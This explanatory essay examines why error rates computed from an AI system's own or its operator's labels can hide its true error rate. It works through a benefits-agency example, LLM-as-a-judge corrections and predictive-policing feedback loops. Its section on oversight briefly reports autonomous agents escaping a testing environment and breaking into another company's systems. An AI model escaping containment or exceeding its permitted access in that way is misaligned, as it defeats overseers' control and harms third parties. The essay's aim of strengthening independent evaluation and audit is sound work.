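# Independent ground truth for AI systems whose outputs define their own error labels

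## What an error label is and where it comes from

An error label is a record of whether one output of an AI system was right or wrong. Organisations add up these labels to report how often a system errs, and regulators, courts and customers rely on the totals. In many deployments, the system itself or the organisation that runs it produces the labels, so the totals leave out some mistakes.

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to look for claimants with undeclared income. The software flags 1,000 people, and the agency writes to all of them. Anyone who fails to send back proof of innocence within thirty days is recorded as a confirmed case. Twenty people send proof that clears them. The file now holds 980 confirmed cases and 20 mistakes, so the agency reports that its software is wrong 2% of the time. An outside checker who went through the bank and tax records of the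 same 1,000 people would confirm only 600. If the checker gets every case right, the software was wrong about 400 people, or 40%.

Some notation keeps the pieces apart. *Ground truth*, written Y, is the actual state of the case: Y = 1 if the person had undeclared income and Y = 0 if not. The *output*, D, is what the system predicts, flags or decides about the case, so D = 1 for everyone it flagged. The *recorded label*, L, is what the file says the truth was. The agency is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and acts on its outputs. It never found out Y, so it compares D with L instead. For the 1,000 flags, that gives two different rates:

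- measured error rate = share of outputs where D ≠ L = 20 / 1,000 = 2%
- true error rate = share of outputs where D ≠ Y = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

The file recorded 20 of the 400 real mistakes as mistakes, a *discovery rate* of 5%. More data would not help. If the agency flagged a million people and treated their silence the same way, it would still report an error rate of about 2%.

The phrase "ground truth" has two uses. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* it means what actually happened, with a warning that the records people use for it can be wrong. For example, a university may keep poor graduation records, and human raters may judge the same event differently. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, it means the value attached to an item of labelled data, which need not match the real world. The agency's 980 confirmations are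 ground truth under the standard's definition but may not be under Google's. Only Google's meaning is useful for counting errors, so Y always stands for what happened and L for what somebody recorded. The letters vary in the research literature. In *Ground(less) Truth*, a paper on the gap between truth and record, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the former and Y for the latter.

### The two-by-two table

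The software flags 1,000 claimants and passes over the rest. Suppose the agency pays 10,000 claimants in total, and the outside checker also reviews the 9,000 who weren't flagged and finds 200 with undeclared income. Every claimant then falls into one of four cells.

| | Undeclared income (Y = 1) | None (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | 600 true positives | 400 false positives | 1,000 |
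| Not flagged (D = 0) | 200 false negatives | 8,800 true negatives | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, like a friend's email in the spam folder, and a false negative is a miss, like spam in the inbox. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 600 out of 800, or 75%. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, software that flagged all 10,000 claimants would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 8%.

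A single error rate over all 10,000 outputs leaves out most of this. The software is wrong about 600 people, or 6%. Software that never flagged anyone would be wrong about only 800, or 8%, because most claimants should not be flagged, so the 6% rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

With L in the columns instead of Y, the file has 980 confirmed flags and 20 false alarms. It has no misses, because nobody checked the 9,000 people the software did not flag and the agency treats them as honest. Precision is 98% and sensitivity is 100%.

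The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves diagnostic tests for sale. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the word "sensitivity" for comparison with a reference standard, which is the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition. That method must not take the new test's result into account. If a company compares its test with anything less, the FDA wants it to report "positive percent agreement". The arithmetic is identical, but the name doesn't imply that the test is correct, since two tests "could agree and both be wrong". By this rule, the agency that compared its software with its own filing system has measured agreement between the two.

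A reference standard can be wrong too. The FDA leaves the choice of the best method to medical and regulatory opinion, and acknowledges that some conditions have no agreed standard. The problem is often worse outside medicine. Guerdan and colleagues point to targets that nobody observes directly, such as the "toxicity" of an online comment or a job applicant's future performance. In such cases, a "true" error rate is the rate against a defined target, and people can disagree about the definition. The agency's problem is simpler because the existence of undeclared income is a matter of fact.

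### Independent labels

What the outside checker has and the agency lacks is an *independent label*: one that, once the truth is fixed, does not vary with the system's output. In symbols,

P(L = 1 | Y, D) = P(L = 1 | Y).

The left side is the chance that the record reads "undeclared income", given both the truth and the output. The right side is the same chance given the truth alone. If the two are equal, then once you know the truth, knowing whether the software flagged someone doesn't help you predict the record.

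The agency's file fails badly because its labels depend heavily on whether the software flagged the claimant. Among honest claimants (Y = 0), the file lists as guilty 380 of the 400 who were flagged (95%) and none of the 8,800 who were not. Among people with undeclared income, it lists all 600 who were flagged and none of the 200 whom the software missed. L is therefore identical to D except for the 20 honest claimants who were flagged but not listed as guilty.

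Independence is different from accuracy. A careless clerk might label every claimant without knowing whom the software flagged, and get one in ten wrong among both real cases and honest people. Among the 1,000 flagged people, the clerk would correctly confirm 540 of the 600 real cases and mistakenly confirm 40 of the 400 honest people. That makes 580 confirmations and a measured error rate of 42%, close to the true 40%. Anyone who knew how often the clerk errs could recover the true number of real cases, N, by solving 580 = 0.9N + 0.1(1,000 − N), which gives 600. The agency's file can't be corrected this way, because that would require knowing how often it is wrong about flagged people in particular, and a short proof shows that the records do not contain that number.

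Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, uses "evaluation sovereignty" to mean the degree to which a system's scores are independent of whoever has authority over the labels. Vasquez distinguishes "silver" labels, which come from an organisation's daily operations, from "gold" labels, which somebody has verified independently. The 980 confirmations are silver labels.

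### Five ways a label can depend on the system

1. The output decides which cases anyone examines, so the other cases have no label (*selective labels*). A bank learns whether people repay only from those to whom it lends, and a reliable borrower whom its software rejected never shows up as a mistake.
2. Information about the recorded outcome, or about people's reaction to it, reaches the model's inputs (*label leakage*). A school's software forecasts which pupils will fail a course, but one of its inputs is a warning letter that the teacher has already sent home, and the same teacher gives the grade.
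3. The output changes the outcome. Software marks a borrower as risky, the bank charges that borrower a higher interest rate, and the extra cost brings on the default.
4. The operator's rule fills in the label when evidence is missing (a *default label*). A parking company counts every fine that nobody appeals as a correct fine, including the fines of drivers who paid to be rid of the matter.
5. The grader shares the system's mistakes. Two pupils learn French from the same misprinted textbook, and one of them marks the other's test.

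One deployment can have several of these at once. The benefits agency has a default label because it treats people who don't reply as guilty, and selective labels because it writes only to the people the software picked.

In label leakage, the output depends on the label, which is the reverse of the other cases. The teacher's opinion influences both the forecast and the grade, so the two tend to agree whether or not the pupil knows the material. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform before any teacher had noticed a problem, which is when a forecast would be useful.

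When a system's output changes the outcome, the record can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to compare the output with. The bank wanted to know whether the borrower would default on an ordinary loan, but the record shows only that the borrower defaulted on the loan the bank actually gave. Guerdan and colleagues therefore treat this as a causal inference problem, because the right comparison is with what would have happened under the other decision, which the records don't contain. The distortion can also make a system look worse than it is. If a school gives extra tuition to every pupil whom its software expects to fail, some of them will pass because of the tuition, and a simple count will score those correct warnings as errors.

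Mistakes that the grader and the system share are the hardest to notice, because the grader may work separately and never see the system's output. That separation gives no protection when both learned from the same faulty material. Automatic tools can have the same problem. *Confident learning*, a common way to find wrong labels in a dataset, trains a model on the labels and then looks for places where the model disagrees with them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of labelled documents, points out that this works only if most of the labels are correct. If the errors are frequent and all lean the same way, the model learns them, and its predictions then match the wrong labels instead of exposing them. An *AI judge*, an AI model that scores the outputs of another model or of itself, runs a similar risk when the two models learned from similar data.

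Researchers have classified these cases before, using other criteria. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into: who applies, what applicants are like, what the system can observe about them, how things turn out for them, or which data go into the next version of the model. Its examples include the bank that learns only from its own borrowers and the interest rate that causes a default. Guerdan and colleagues sort cases by the statistical problem that results, and also include selective labels and decisions that alter outcomes. Neither scheme has a separate category for default labels or shared mistakes, though both would fit under what Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error, which covers any systematic gap between the truth and the record.

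The difference is partly one of purpose. Pagan and colleagues care about what happens to a system over time, so they look for decisions that feed back into the process. When a decision changes an outcome, as with the borrower's default, they count a loop only if that outcome is used again, for example to retrain the model. An error rate can be misleading without such a loop. If the benefits agency ran the same software unchanged for ten years, the 2% would be as wrong in the first year as in the last.

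### Why the source of the label matters to oversight

Suppose a flagged claimant takes the agency to court. The agency's lawyer tells the judge that the software is wrong 2% of the time, and the judge, with nothing else to go on, concludes that the claimant is almost certainly guilty. The true chance that a randomly chosen flagged person is guilty is 60%. Given the same 2% figure, a safety team that suspends any software whose flags are wrong more than 5% of the time would leave this software running. Both the judge and the team reasoned correctly from the figure they were given, but the operator kept the cases that would have shown it was wrong.

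This is the usual arrangement. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that the instructions for a high-risk system state its accuracy and the measures used. The requirement starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The article also requires safeguards against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, but it does not specify who must label the cases behind the declared accuracy. The FDA likewise relies on results submitted by the maker of a test, but its non-binding guidance recommends that the maker submit the full two-by-two table, explain its choice of benchmark and account for every subject, including those left out of the analysis. A benefits agency held to the same standard would have to disclose that it never checked 9,000 of its claimants.

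Outsiders see even less of the most capable AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors with access to confidential material should replace companies "grading their own homework". They find that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

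Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get only limited access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. Some evaluators now work inside AI companies with much deeper access. Goyal and colleagues note that there are few of them, and that the larger group of outside auditors is more independent but sees much less.

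## Why a system's own records cannot reveal its true error rate

The benefits agency's file shows 980 confirmed cases and 20 mistakes among the 1,000 people its software flagged, but the software was actually wrong about 400 people. Even a good statistician couldn't work out that number from the file, however long it is, without some outside knowledge of how the labels came about.

### What independence requires

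Among people with the same true status, an independent label does not vary with the system's output. A good label and a good system still agree most of the time because both follow the truth, so agreement alone does not show that the label depends on the system. A test for independence has to compare the labels of flagged and unflagged people separately among the honest and among the guilty, which only someone who knows the truth can do.

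Labels can be accurate without being independent, the reverse of the careless clerk's labels. Suppose a system gets 99% of 10,000 cases right, and its operator records every output as the truth. The labels are then 99% accurate, but they show none of the system's 100 errors because L equals D in every case.

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence either. Suppose the agency pays an accounting firm to audit its software. The firm receives the agency's file, counts 980 confirmations and 20 mistakes, and certifies an error rate of 2%. It has its own staff and no stake in the result, but it relies on the agency's labels. Reopening every case would help little if the firm's staff knew that the software had flagged the person and sided with the software whenever the evidence was thin. An agency clerk who worked from bank records and never saw the flags would come closer to independence,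 though outsiders would have to trust the agency's account of how the clerk worked.

A system and its labels can share errors for physical reasons. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, discusses rapid COVID-19 tests, which manufacturers had to compare with laboratory PCR tests. Both tests use swabs, usually from the same part of the nose or throat. If there is no virus at that spot, both are likely to miss the infection, even if the laboratory works independently.

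### The argument, step by step

1. The true error rate is the share of outputs where D ≠ Y.
2. An overseer who has only the operator's records sees D and L for each case, but not Y.
3. Those records do not show how often L is wrong, or whether it tends to be wrong in the same cases as D.
4. Many different true error rates therefore fit the same records.

The records don't show how often L is wrong. To learn how often the records wrongly confirm honest people, someone would first have to know which people are honest. The records don't identify them, which is why the error rate has to be estimated.

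A little algebra shows how much room this leaves. Among the flagged people, let g be the share who have undeclared income, c the chance that the file confirms a guilty person, and h the chance that it confirms an honest one. Then

share confirmed = g × c + (1 − g) × h.

The file supplies the left side, 0.98, and none of the three unknowns on the right. Even if the file confirms every guilty person, so that c = 1, the answer still depends on h:

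| Chance that the file confirms an honest flagged person (h) | Guilty people among the 1,000 flagged | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 980 | 2% |
| 90% | 800 | 20% |
| 95% | 600 | 40% |
| 98% | 0 | 100% |

Every row produces 980 confirmations and 20 mistakes. The agency's true error rate is 40%, but nothing in its file rules out the other three. By reporting 2%, the agency in effect assumes that h is zero, meaning that every honest person sent back proof.

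The economist Charles Manski developed a general theory of such problems. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he writes that "data alone do not suffice" and that inference always needs assumptions about the population and how the data were gathered. In a *partially identified* problem, the data narrow the answer to a range, and only further assumptions or a different kind of data can narrow it more.

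### Two worlds with identical records

An example from Obradović shows that an overseer can't determine a system's true error rate just from knowing how accurate the labels are in general. For instance, it wouldn't be enough to know from tests elsewhere that the checking method is right 90% of the time.

Scaled to 100 patients, it has 50 who are ill and 50 who are healthy. An established test supplies the labels, and it is wrong about five patients in each group. A new test, which is the system under examination, gives these results:

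| | Labelled ill | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 45 | 5 |
| New test negative | 5 | 45 |

The two tests disagree about 10 patients, so the new test's measured error rate is 10%. At least two different situations could have produced this table.

- **World A.** The new test is right about everyone. The 10 disagreements are the established test's 10 mistakes.
- **World B.** The new test is wrong about 20 patients. It repeats all 10 of the established test's mistakes, which show up as agreement, and it makes 10 more of its own.

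The true error rate is 0% in World A and 20% in World B, and every value in between is possible. The labels are equally accurate in both worlds. The worlds differ in whether the two tests fail on the same patients, and nobody can tell this without knowing who is ill.

An overseer who assumed that the tests' errors were independent would conclude that the new test is perfect, which would be badly wrong in World B. If the tests use the same kind of sample, a weaker assumption may be easier to defend, namely that whenever the established test is wrong about a patient, the new one is more likely than not to make the same mistake. Obradović shows that the true error rate then lies between 10% and 20%, so the measured 10% is the lowest it could be.

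The effect can be large. BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid COVID-19 test, missed 8.3% of PCR-confirmed infections in the interim results of the study behind its US emergency authorisation, and 15.4% in the final results. Drawing on other research, Obradović assumed that PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections. Of every 100 infected people, PCR would then find 90, and by the final figures the rapid test would catch about 76 of those. Few people tested positive on the rapid test and negative on PCR, so the rapid test can have caught at most about four of the ten infections PCR missed. Its true miss rate would therefore be between 20% and 23.9%. The FDA had asked for a sensitivity of at least 80%, which the test may not have reached.

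Label errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. In World A, a perfect test appears to be wrong 10% of the time because some of the labels are wrong. The system's records don't show whether its apparent error rate is too high or too low.

### Cases that nobody labelled

Many outputs never get a label at all. Manski's approach is to ask what the missing labels could possibly be and to report the whole range. If an operator checks a share s of its outputs and finds an error rate of e among them, the unchecked outputs could all be right or all be wrong, so

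s × e ≤ true error rate ≤ s × e + (1 − s).

Suppose the operator checks 200 of 1,000 outputs and finds 10 errors. The share checked, s, is 20%, and the error rate among checked outputs, e, is 5%. The other 800 outputs could contain from 0 to 800 errors, so the total is between 10 and 810, and the true error rate is between 1% and 81%.

Most operators would report 5%, which assumes that the unchecked outputs are wrong as often as the checked ones. That assumption is reasonable for a random audit, but much less so if the software chose which outputs to check. The range is 80 points wide because 80% of the outputs are unchecked, so checking 2,000 out of 10,000 would leave it just as wide.

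A range of 1% to 81% is too wide for most purposes. An overseer can narrow it by making an explicit assumption. For example, if unchecked outputs are wrong at most twice as often as checked ones, the true error rate lies between 1% and 9%. Anyone who doubts that assumption can replace "twice" with another number and recalculate the range.

The agency has evidence about only the 20 people who sent proof. The other 980 did not respond, so their cases are unlabelled, even though the agency counts them as correct by default. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%, the same range as in the earlier table, and the agency reports 2%.

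### Correcting labels whose noise is known

Anyone who knew how often the careless clerk erred could correct the clerk's count. The same approach works when a checker makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates, as long as neither rate depends on the output. Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 outputs and marks 14% of them as errors. Earlier trials on cases with known answers showed that the reviewer catches 80% of real errors (the reviewer's sensitivity) and passes 95% of correct outputs (the reviewer's specificity). The marked outputs are a mixture of real errors and false accusations:

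observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%.

The count confirms it. With 120 real errors, the reviewer catches 96 and wrongly marks 44 of the 880 correct outputs, which makes 140.

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) apply it to AI judges.

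The correction still needs information from outside the system's records, because the sensitivity and specificity have to come from cases where somebody has established the truth. Lee and colleagues calculate how many such cases are needed. In their example, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of a model's answers as correct. Estimating the model's true accuracy to within a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

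An inaccurate reviewer also magnifies errors in the observed rate. With the reviewer above, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.3 points. If the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, little better than a coin toss, the same error would move it by 10 points.

The correction also fails when the labels depend on the output. Over all 10,000 claimants, the agency's file lists 75% of the guilty and clears 95.9% of the honest. It lists 9.8% of claimants as guilty, and from these three figures the formula correctly gives a rate of 8%, or 800 people with undeclared income. But with the same 75% and 95.9%, the formula gives a rate of 132% for the 1,000 flagged people. The 95.9% is an average that does not fit this group, because the file clears only 5% of the honest people the software flagged, while it clears all the honest people the software did not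 flag.

A system's records can sometimes refute an assumption, as when they yield an impossible estimate of 132%, but they can never confirm independence. Wrong estimates often look plausible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge grade two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one sensitivity and one specificity for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points lower. Because the interval excluded zero, the wrong result still looked statistically solid.

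The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Qwen's. With separate figures for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval was too wide to be useful (from 64 points lower to 53 points higher). Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction right but put the gap at about 15 points, three times the true size. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model before trusting any shared correction. That requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the expected saving.

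### Whether there is a truth to be wrong about

All of this assumes that a true label, Y, exists. But whether a comment is "toxic" or a dead man was a "combatant" depends partly on a definition. One might argue that if the operator writes the definition, the operator's label is the truth, and there is no hidden error rate to find.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a US hospital for 11 months as they evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had high reported accuracy but performed below expectations in the hospital's own trials. Looking for the reason, the managers began to question the labels, which came largely from expert radiologists. One manager said they did not know whether the radiologist was right.

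Their doubts covered several different problems. Whether a patient has breast cancer is a matter of fact, and a biopsy or long-term follow-up can usually settle it. The hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion in most cases because better evidence was expensive and often hard to get. For brain tumours, the profession has several standards for drawing the tumour's edge, and they produce different outlines. For chest X-rays, the managers decided to count an enlarged heart as "normal", which changed how many patients the software moved up the queue even though no patient's heart had changed. The objection from convention applies somewhat to the tumour outlines and strongly to the X-rays, but not to breast cancer, where the hospital just lacked the evidence.

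Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, take the objection further and argue that people construct every ground truth, even one based on direct measurement. In one example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate. The researchers then regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which figure is right depends on what people decide to use the map for, such as choosing where to land a rover.

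That is a good reason to publish the categories along with the score, but the operator can still be wrong. Once the 14 types are fixed, the model either matches them or it doesn't. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction at Facebook between whether the company's rule against bullying is a good one and whether a reviewer applied it correctly to a given post. Even someone who dislikes the policy can judge the second question, which the paper assesses by comparing the reviewer's decision with that of an expert in the written policy.

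Independence depends on whether the definition of a label can change to fit the system's output. If the operator writes the definition down before the system runs and keeps to it, the outputs can be wrong by that definition. But when "toxic" comes to mean whatever a filter removed, the measured error rate is zero by definition, regardless of how well the filter works.

A practical answer is to record the observable facts separately from the classification based on them. Högberg and colleagues describe a popular dataset of mushrooms whose compilers labelled every species of unknown edibility poisonous and kept only the final label. Nobody can tell from the dataset which species were known to be poisonous, so nobody can measure how well a classifier does on those alone. If the compilers had kept the original three categories, anyone could have applied a different rule. Similarly, a platform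 could store each rater's reaction to a comment before deciding how many complaints make it toxic. A military could record a dead man's age, where he was and whether he was armed before applying its rule about who counts as a combatant. A critic who rejects the rule could then recalculate the error rate under another one.

Somebody still has to choose which facts to record. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, another of Högberg and colleagues' examples, counts a crater as fresh only if images of the site exist from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters probably fail this test because no earlier image exists.

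Independent verification also requires deciding whose labels to trust. Vasquez tested models that assign subject labels to US Department of Energy research records, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. For broad subjects, the models scored about 0.64 against the department's working labels but only 0.37 against a set of 1,000 records that Vasquez had reviewed by hand. For narrow keywords, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.03, partly because the second comparison used a stricter scoring method. The results are good evidence that the two sets of labels disagree, but much weaker evidence that the reviewed set is the correct one, because Vasquez reviewed the records alone.

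## Labels collected only where the system looked: predictive policing

The benefits agency never checked the 9,000 claimants its software passed over, so their cases had no real labels. Predictive policing can leave areas without labels in the same way. Software forecasts where crime will happen, and a police force sends officers there and records the crimes they find. The force then uses those records to judge the old forecasts and make new ones. An area that officers rarely visit can look safe because no one was there to record its crimes.

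### How a place-based forecast works

Place-based systems forecast locations, not people. Much of the research on them concerns PredPol, a US company founded in 2012, because it published its method when few of its competitors did. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty US cities used PredPol by 2015.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method, which comes from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks nearby for a while, and a burglary seems to do something similar for the houses around it. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and calculates a crime rate for each one:

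λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the square's background rate. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the square, which happened at times tᵢ. Each sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω measures how fast that extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, which doubles it. About half of that increase remains after a week. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the past year's records, ranks all the squares every day, and marks the top 20 as boxes on a patrol map.

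The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. Every tᵢ in the formula is the time of a recorded crime, so if the police record more of the crime in one neighbourhood than in another, the difference enters both μ and the aftershocks, even though race is not an input. PredPol has nevertheless said that leaving out race rules out the civil rights violations seen with other kinds of predictive policing (The Markup, 2021).

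### Discovered and reported incidents

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) separates two kinds of record. A *discovered incident* is a crime that officers observe because the force sent them to the area. A *reported incident* is a crime that a resident tells the police about, for example by calling the emergency number.

Here the output, D, is whether the software sent a patrol to the area, and the recorded label, L, is whether the crime is in the records. A drug deal has no victim to call the police, so it rarely enters the records unless an officer is nearby, and L therefore depends heavily on D. A burglary victim can call whether or not a patrol was in the street, so L depends much less on D for burglaries.

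Changes in enforcement alone can greatly alter how many incidents the police discover. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a doctoral thesis on algorithms in policing, cites research on arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City. These arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences. They also moved from transit stations and tourist areas in Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. The housing police, who had recorded no such arrests in 1994, made 3,769 in 2003. Software trained on those records would have treated the rise in arrests in public housing as a surge in drug crime there.

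Police forces also sometimes distort their records on purpose. Isaac cites a 1941 warning that departments tended to report whatever made their work look good. Police records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices are commonly called "dirty data", a phrase associated with Richardson, Schultz and Crawford. No formula applied afterwards can recover crimes that police chose not to record.

### The Oakland simulation

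Measuring how far police records depart from actual crime requires a count of crimes that doesn't come from the police. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) derives one for drug offences in Oakland, California, from a 2011 national health survey that asked people about their drug use. Lum and Isaac combined the survey results with a *synthetic population*, a simulated set of residents built from census data to match the city's demographics. They then estimated the number of drug users in every grid square in Oakland.

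A health survey comes much closer to an independent label than an arrest record does. People may lie in their answers, but the answers should not depend on whether the police patrolled their street that week. The survey would not be fully independent if people in heavily policed areas were more afraid to admit drug use than people elsewhere. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that some people conceal their drug use, but argue that people have a much stronger motive to hide drugs from the police than from health officials, who can't arrest them.

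The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

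This result involves no feedback, because Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes the police discovered. In a second simulation, they raised observed crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the additional crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares climbed steadily relative to the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime but does not measure how much more they find in practice.

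Lum answered several objections to the study in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One objection was that the survey estimates place drug users at home, but people may take drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the police incidents concerned possession, not dealing. This only partly answers the objection, since a party or nightclub may be far from home. But travel could explain a 200-fold difference in arrests only if people went to a very small part of the city.

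Another objection was that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum answered that drug crime is where an outside survey exists, which makes it possible to measure the gap. Isaac adds in his thesis that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails to the San Francisco police.

### Why patrols can run away from the truth

Ensign and colleagues use a simple model to prove that a feedback loop can arise even if every officer is perfectly fair. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for each crime recorded in A and one black ball for each crime recorded in B.

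1. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.
3. The next morning the officer draws from the new mixture.

The share of red balls is both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The model assumes that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at the area's true rate. Ideally, an area with a quarter of the crime would get a quarter of the patrols.

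Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime, so each should get half the patrols. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer discovers the first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and A gets the next patrol with a probability of two in three. That makes the next discovery more likely to be in A too. The shares eventually settle, but they can settle anywhere, and a final split of 10 to 90 is as likely as an even one.

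In general, the final share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. Its average is r / (r + b), the share of red balls in the starting data. More starting data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A would end up with about 62% of the patrols, give or take a few points, although it has only half of the total crime. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a coin would discover similar numbers of crimes in each and learn that their crime levels were equal.

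Now let the chance of discovering a crime on a visit be 10% in A and 11% in B. B has about 52% of the crime. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B).

This chance is 52.4% if half the balls are black and 90.8% if 90% are. Whatever the mixture, B's share of the new balls is a little higher than its share of the old ones, so its total share keeps growing. In the long run B gets all the patrols.

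However, the long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. If each area starts with one ball and chance variation averages out, B needs about 31 billion recorded crimes before it holds 90% of the balls. Over any realistic period, a few chance discoveries at the start would affect the shares more than the one-point difference in crime. The shares shift much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does when it trains only on the past year, or if the crime rates are further apart.

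### Adding reports from residents

Most real systems also use reported incidents, which come in from both areas every day regardless of where the officer is. Suppose the rates are now 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, for discovered and reported incidents alike, and the system gives each kind half the weight. If A gets a share x of the patrols, the average weight added each day is

- for A: 0.5 × 0.1 × x + 0.5 × 0.1
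- for B: 0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × 0.3

The shares stop moving when A's part of the new weight equals x. Ensign and colleagues solve this in general:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ\*κ]

In this formula, λ\* is A's true share of crime, which is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. κ is the total weight of reported incidents divided by the weighted gap between the areas' discovery rates, which is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 2. The formula gives 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5) ≈ 0.177, so A gets about 18% of the patrols despite having 25% of the crime.

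The size of the error depends on how much weight the system puts on what its own patrols discover:

| Weight on discovered incidents | A's share of patrols (correct share: 25%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

A system that relies almost entirely on residents' reports therefore does little harm in this model, as long as residents in both areas report the same proportion of crime.

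Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with the Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents to the area with the second most, and then to an area picked at random. They used the records to set the starting balls and the survey estimates to set the true rates.

| Area | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
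| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random area | 7 | 2.36 |

The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. It should have received 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area. When the simulations used only discovered incidents, both moved towards sending the top area 100% of the patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, which limited the simulated system's memory.

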